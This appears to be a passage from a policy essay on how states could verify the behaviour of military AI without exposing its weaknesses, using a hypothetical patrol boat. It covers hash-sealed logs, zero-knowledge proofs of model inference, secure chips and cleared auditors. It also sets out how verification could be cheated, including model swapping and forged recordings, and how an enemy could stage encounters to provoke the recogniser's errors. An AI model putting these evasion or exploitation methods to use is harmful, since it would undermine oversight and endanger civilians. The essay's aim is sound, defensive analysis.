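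States also have more reason to break rules once they are fighting. In the First World War, prize law required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and their governments eventually gave up the rules. CNAS (2022) gives another example, the failed attempts to restrain the bombing of cities. The record in tense peacetime is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. But when Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020, both sides generally kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms, which probably saved lives.

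### Publishing how the tests work

A navy could publish how it tests the boat without publishing the results. CNAS compares this with weapons reviews, which the United States urges other states to conduct, though it rarely publishes its own. The navy might announce that new software must complete 5,000 encounters with ordinary crews, some in low sun, and that an office independent of the builders must approve it.

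Such an announcement proves little to the neighbour, because the navy could describe a process it does not follow. It is more useful at home, where legislators and auditors could compare the published process with the files, and an official who had skipped the trials in low sun would have to explain why. The announcement also has to be fairly general, because if the navy published every condition it had tested and the list did not include fog, an enemy would know that the navy had not tested how the boat behaved in fog.

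States could go further and agree on common test standards. The biggest objection is that these might help a rival build more effective weapons. A rival that learned to test properly would field a boat that hit fewer trawlers by mistake, but the boat might also be better at hitting warships. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a rival's reliable weapons are more dangerous than its unreliable ones.

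Whether behaviour can be checked without exposing weaknesses probably depends on the test. A good trial of the gun lock protects fishermen and gives the rival almost no advantage in battle. A method for finding camouflage that hides a warship from a recogniser would help the rival fight. States can share the first kind of method and keep the second secret. There is a precedent from nuclear weapons. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its warheads, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit locks too.

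Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, want states to exchange some results as well, including those of red teams. They argue that such results show what a model does without revealing how its makers built it. This protects the design, but the patrol boat's navy is more worried about the boat's vulnerabilities, which are mostly what a red team's report lists.

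They also make a good argument for disclosure. If a state has already told its rival about a flaw that later causes an incident, the rival is more likely to believe it was an accident. After its boat shot a trawler at sunrise, the navy would like the neighbour to believe the same. But ordinary disclosure would help only if the navy had told the neighbour about the glare beforehand.

### Sealing a record now and opening it later

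Cryptography offers a way round this problem. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short code. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the code comes out different, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to make a second file with the same code. A party that publishes the code has committed itself to the contents without revealing them. For the patrol boat, it would work like this:

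1. The boat records what its cameras and radar detected, how the software labelled each vessel, what the operator ordered and when the gun fired.
2. The navy's computer adds a long random number to the record and calculates the hash.
3. The navy sends the hash to a neutral body, which notes the time. The record stays with the navy.
4. Months later, the boat shoots at a trawler, and an inquiry asks for the record of those minutes.
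5. The navy hands over the record and the random number. The inquiry calculates the hash again and compares it with the one that the neutral body received.

If the two codes match, nobody has altered the record since the navy sealed it. Without the random number, an enemy who suspected that a short record consisted of the words "handed over control at 06:10" could test that guess by hashing the words and comparing the codes.

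The navy can reveal part of a boat's record for a day while keeping its route for the rest of that day secret. It can split the record into 86,400 one-second pieces, hash each piece with its own random number, then hash the results in pairs, repeating until one code remains. To prove that a particular second belongs to the sealed record, the navy hands over that second and 17 hashes.

The glare report could go through the same steps. The navy would send the report's hash to the neutral body before the boat's first patrol and open the report only after an accident, to show that it had known about the problem and had not invented an excuse. A dishonest navy could seal a hundred reports, each describing a different fault, and open the one that suited it, so the neutral body would need to know how many reports the navy had sealed and to inspect the others in confidence. An honest navy might also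 be reluctant to use this method, because the opened report would prove that it knew about the fault and sent the boat out anyway.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed sealed records for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Software inspections cannot show whether a weapon is autonomous or remotely controlled, so the scheme would check each attack afterwards. Altmann updated the scheme in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The operator's console would record the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. A "glass box", whose design everyone could inspect, would store a hash of this record and the time. A second box on the weapon would record when it fired.

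Using two boxes, one for the console and one for the weapon, makes forgery harder. The console sends its code to the weapon, so finding that code in the weapon's box shows that the console and weapon were in contact. The console's time stamp must also come before the shot. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes during visits and could later ask for the records behind some of them, at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann's examples of suspicious behaviour are a reaction too fast for a person and a swarm that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators.

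Random checks are more likely to catch a state that cheats often. If 10 of 200 attacks had no human operator and the organisation opened 20 records at random, it would have a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If only one attack broke the rule, the chance would be 10%.

A seal proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when the navy sealed it. The navy could feed a prepared video into the recorder, use an unregistered weapon, or falsely report that a box had sunk with the boat. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack has to send its data to the control station first, which it can't do if the enemy is jamming the link. Even a genuine video of hands on the controls shows that somebody pressed the button, but not that the person had time to think. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically.

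As Gubrud and Altmann say, a thief who stole the hashes would get only gibberish, but the time stamps would show when each attack took place and how many there had been. A navy could avoid this by sealing one record at midnight every day, whether or not anything had happened.

The records reveal more about weaknesses once the navy opens them. A log of the trawler shooting would show the software mistaking a fishing boat, seen against a low sun, for an armed craft. Altmann would delay the release by months, though probably not much more than a year, until the information no longer mattered to the fighting. The navy would have to fix the glare problem within that time.

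Hashes can also reveal a change of software. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests storing the hash of a program after an inspection so that inspectors can later check whether the same program is still there. The neighbour would learn how often the navy updated its boats' software, but not what had changed. CSET also proposes inspecting the hardware to see whether a system contains AI chips and what they control. If an inspector traced the wire from the patrol boat's gun to a simple lock and found that the recogniser's chip could not bypass it, he would have good evidence that the boat needs an operator's permission to fire, but he would also have seen the inside of the boat.

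### Proving a test result without showing the test

Sealed records stay secret only until somebody opens them, whereas a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove something about an AI model, a computer turns each step of the model's arithmetic into an equation, then answers random challenges about the equations. If the arithmetic were false, the answers would almost certainly fail the check. Random masks hide the actual numbers.

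The navy could first publish a hash of its recogniser. Both sides would then draw 5,000 test images at random from a pool they had assembled together and locked away. The navy would run the test and publish a proof that the hashed model misread no more than 10 images, or one in 500. The neighbour would not see the model or learn which images it had misread. The hash has to come first because a navy that knew the images in advance could train a model to pass.

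Recent systems can do this for far larger models than the patrol boat would carry. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters (learned numbers). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a response. Anthropic hopes that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (November 2026) described a system that proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

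| System | Model size | Time to prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Slow |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or word fragments | Not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, with 16 billion in use for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, each proof checks only one token of the response |

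Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it checks, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. A boat could not prove each decision as it made it, but there is time to produce proofs for tests ashore. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that full zero-knowledge checks suit audits on request.

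The cost is also modest. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so 5,000 would cost $320 and keep one processor busy for a little over five days. The patrol boat's recogniser could be hundreds of times smaller than the model in that test. But Sable would be a poor choice for the navy because each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so four rounds of 5,000 tests would be enough to expose them.

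Methods that need less computation give up some certainty. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because it opens only sampled parts of the calculation, but it reveals some of the model's weights and rests on weaker assumptions. Song's system also uses sampling. At its default settings, a cheat could replace just under half of the computation and still pass, but a stricter threshold is possible with more computation.

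Most of these systems also prove the behaviour of a whole-number copy of the model, because ordinary models use rounded decimals and the rounding can differ slightly from one machine to another. In Solberg's main test, the copy's first choice of next token matched the original's 86% of the time. The navy could avoid this mismatch by installing the whole-number version on the boat, but it would then have to repeat its sea trials.

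A harder problem is linking the proof to the boat. Song notes that such a proof shows that someone holds a valid record of the computation, but not which machine performed it. The neighbour could therefore be certain that a model had passed while the boat ran a different one. Even a perfect proof would not reveal a dirty lens or a kind of trawler that was missing from the images. And if the two sides agreed on a separate test for low sun, the neighbour could learn from a failure when to attack, as with an information barrier.

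Secure hardware could help show that the boat is running the program the proof covers. Some chips hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement about which program they are running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that drones might use such chips to prove that they comply with certain laws of war and require a person in the loop. Compliance with the laws of war would be much harder to prove, because nobody can write an exact test for whether a target is a civilian, whereas a chip can easily block firing without an operator's code.

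Secure chips run at nearly full speed, but both sides have to trust them. Song points out that these chips shift trust to the manufacturer's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to attack. The neighbour would not accept a chip from the navy's own country, and the navy would not put the neighbour's chip beside its gun. The boat's owner also has months alone with the chip to try to break it.

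*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data centre, trusted by both sides, that would rerun a model and report only the answer. The staff or machines there would need access to the code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. For an image recogniser, a sealed room with a few computers would be enough, but both sides would still have to agree on who builds it.

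### Letting a few people see everything

A simpler arrangement is to give outside auditors security clearances, let them read the whole file and publish only their judgement. Britain did something like this with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, engineers with British clearances examined the company's code at a centre in Banbury that Huawei owned and paid for, and a board under the country's cyber security chief later published yearly reports. In 2019 the board said that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It criticised Huawei's engineering without publishing a list of flaws that attackers could exploit. The engineers also struggled to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the networks, and a neighbour would have the same problem with the patrol boat.

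Auditors with security clearance could run their own trials in conditions such as dawn light, read the reports that managers had softened and ask the test engineers what was missing. Telling auditors about a system's weaknesses is a small risk to secrecy compared with telling every crew. But the government chooses whom to clear and can withdraw a clearance, so auditors who want more work have a reason to soften their criticism. A rival state would not trust auditors picked by that government, nor would the government clear auditors picked by the rival. Auditors are therefore better suited to reassuring a state's own public, and perhaps its allies.

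Delayed release needs less trust, since everyone eventually sees the evidence. The timing should depend on whether the weakness has been repaired, as well as on how much time has passed. If the navy published the glare report after a year but had not fixed the boats, or an ally still used the old software, the enemy could exploit the weakness. Retraining may also leave a related weakness, as it did in the Go program KataGo, so the navy should have a red team attack the new version before it publishes anything about the old one.

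The navy could also publish failure rates without naming the conditions that cause the failures. The overall rate of one error in 400 is safe to release but misleading. It would be better to announce that the boat misreads one vessel in 20 in the worst permitted condition, without saying what that condition is.

Withholding the condition protects a narrow weakness much better than a broad one. Suppose an enemy stages encounters across the 108 combinations of light, sea, visibility and vessel described earlier, and can tell from the patrol boat's movements when it has misread a vessel. If the boat fails one time in 20 in only one combination, the enemy needs about 6,480 encounters for a 95% chance of provoking an error. At ten minutes each, that takes 45 days without a break. But glare affects every combination with low sun, a third of the total, so at the same failure rate the enemy needs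 only about 180 encounters, or 30 hours.

### What would correct the commander

The planning officer who sent the boat out at sunrise would gain different things from each of these measures.

| Measure | What she would learn | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Nothing about dawn | Very little |
| Published test process | That she should ask about low sun | Which conditions nobody tested, if the list is complete |
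| Sealed logs of incidents | Nothing until someone opens them | Dates and numbers of incidents, unless the navy seals on a fixed schedule |
| Zero-knowledge test result | Whether the boat passed overall | The weakness, if each condition has its own test |
| Delayed release | Nothing in time for the patrol | A weakness that the navy may have repaired |
| Average error rate | A number that misleads her | Very little |
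| Worst-condition error rate | That the boat can be 20 times worse than its manual suggests | That it is worth looking for the condition |
| Auditor's note on missing findings | That she has not seen everything | That a hidden flaw exists |

An auditor's note would help the most relative to how much it reveals. In the earlier example of 100 systems, the navy scored −36 under the commander who did not know that findings were missing. Telling her what share was missing would have raised the score only to 0.

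Suppose an auditor who can read every file marks each system "complete" if the commander has seen all the serious findings about it, and "incomplete" otherwise. He marks 24 systems as incomplete. She holds those back and fields the other 68, of which 8 have flaws that the tests missed. The navy's score is 60 − (8 × 3) = 36, the same as if every finding had reached her. The auditor's marks raise the score by 72 points without describing any flaw.

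The planning officer would not learn from the word "incomplete" that she should avoid dawn, but she would have a reason to keep the boat in harbour, run her own trials or demand access to the report. If the navy needed the boat at sea, the auditor could add an instruction, such as keeping an operator in control for the first and last hours of daylight. That would protect the trawlers but give a clue to the cause.

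Sealed records could make the auditor's job easier. When a test engineer finished a report, her computer would add the report's hash to a register that her manager could not edit. The auditor could compare the reports in the register with those that had reached the commander. If the register held seven serious findings and the commander had seen two, someone would have to produce the other five. A manager could still press the engineer not to write a report, or to call a serious fault minor before she sealed it.

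An enemy who stole the marks could concentrate on the 24 systems with hidden flaws instead of studying all 100. The navy should therefore show the marks only to the people who decide where each system goes.
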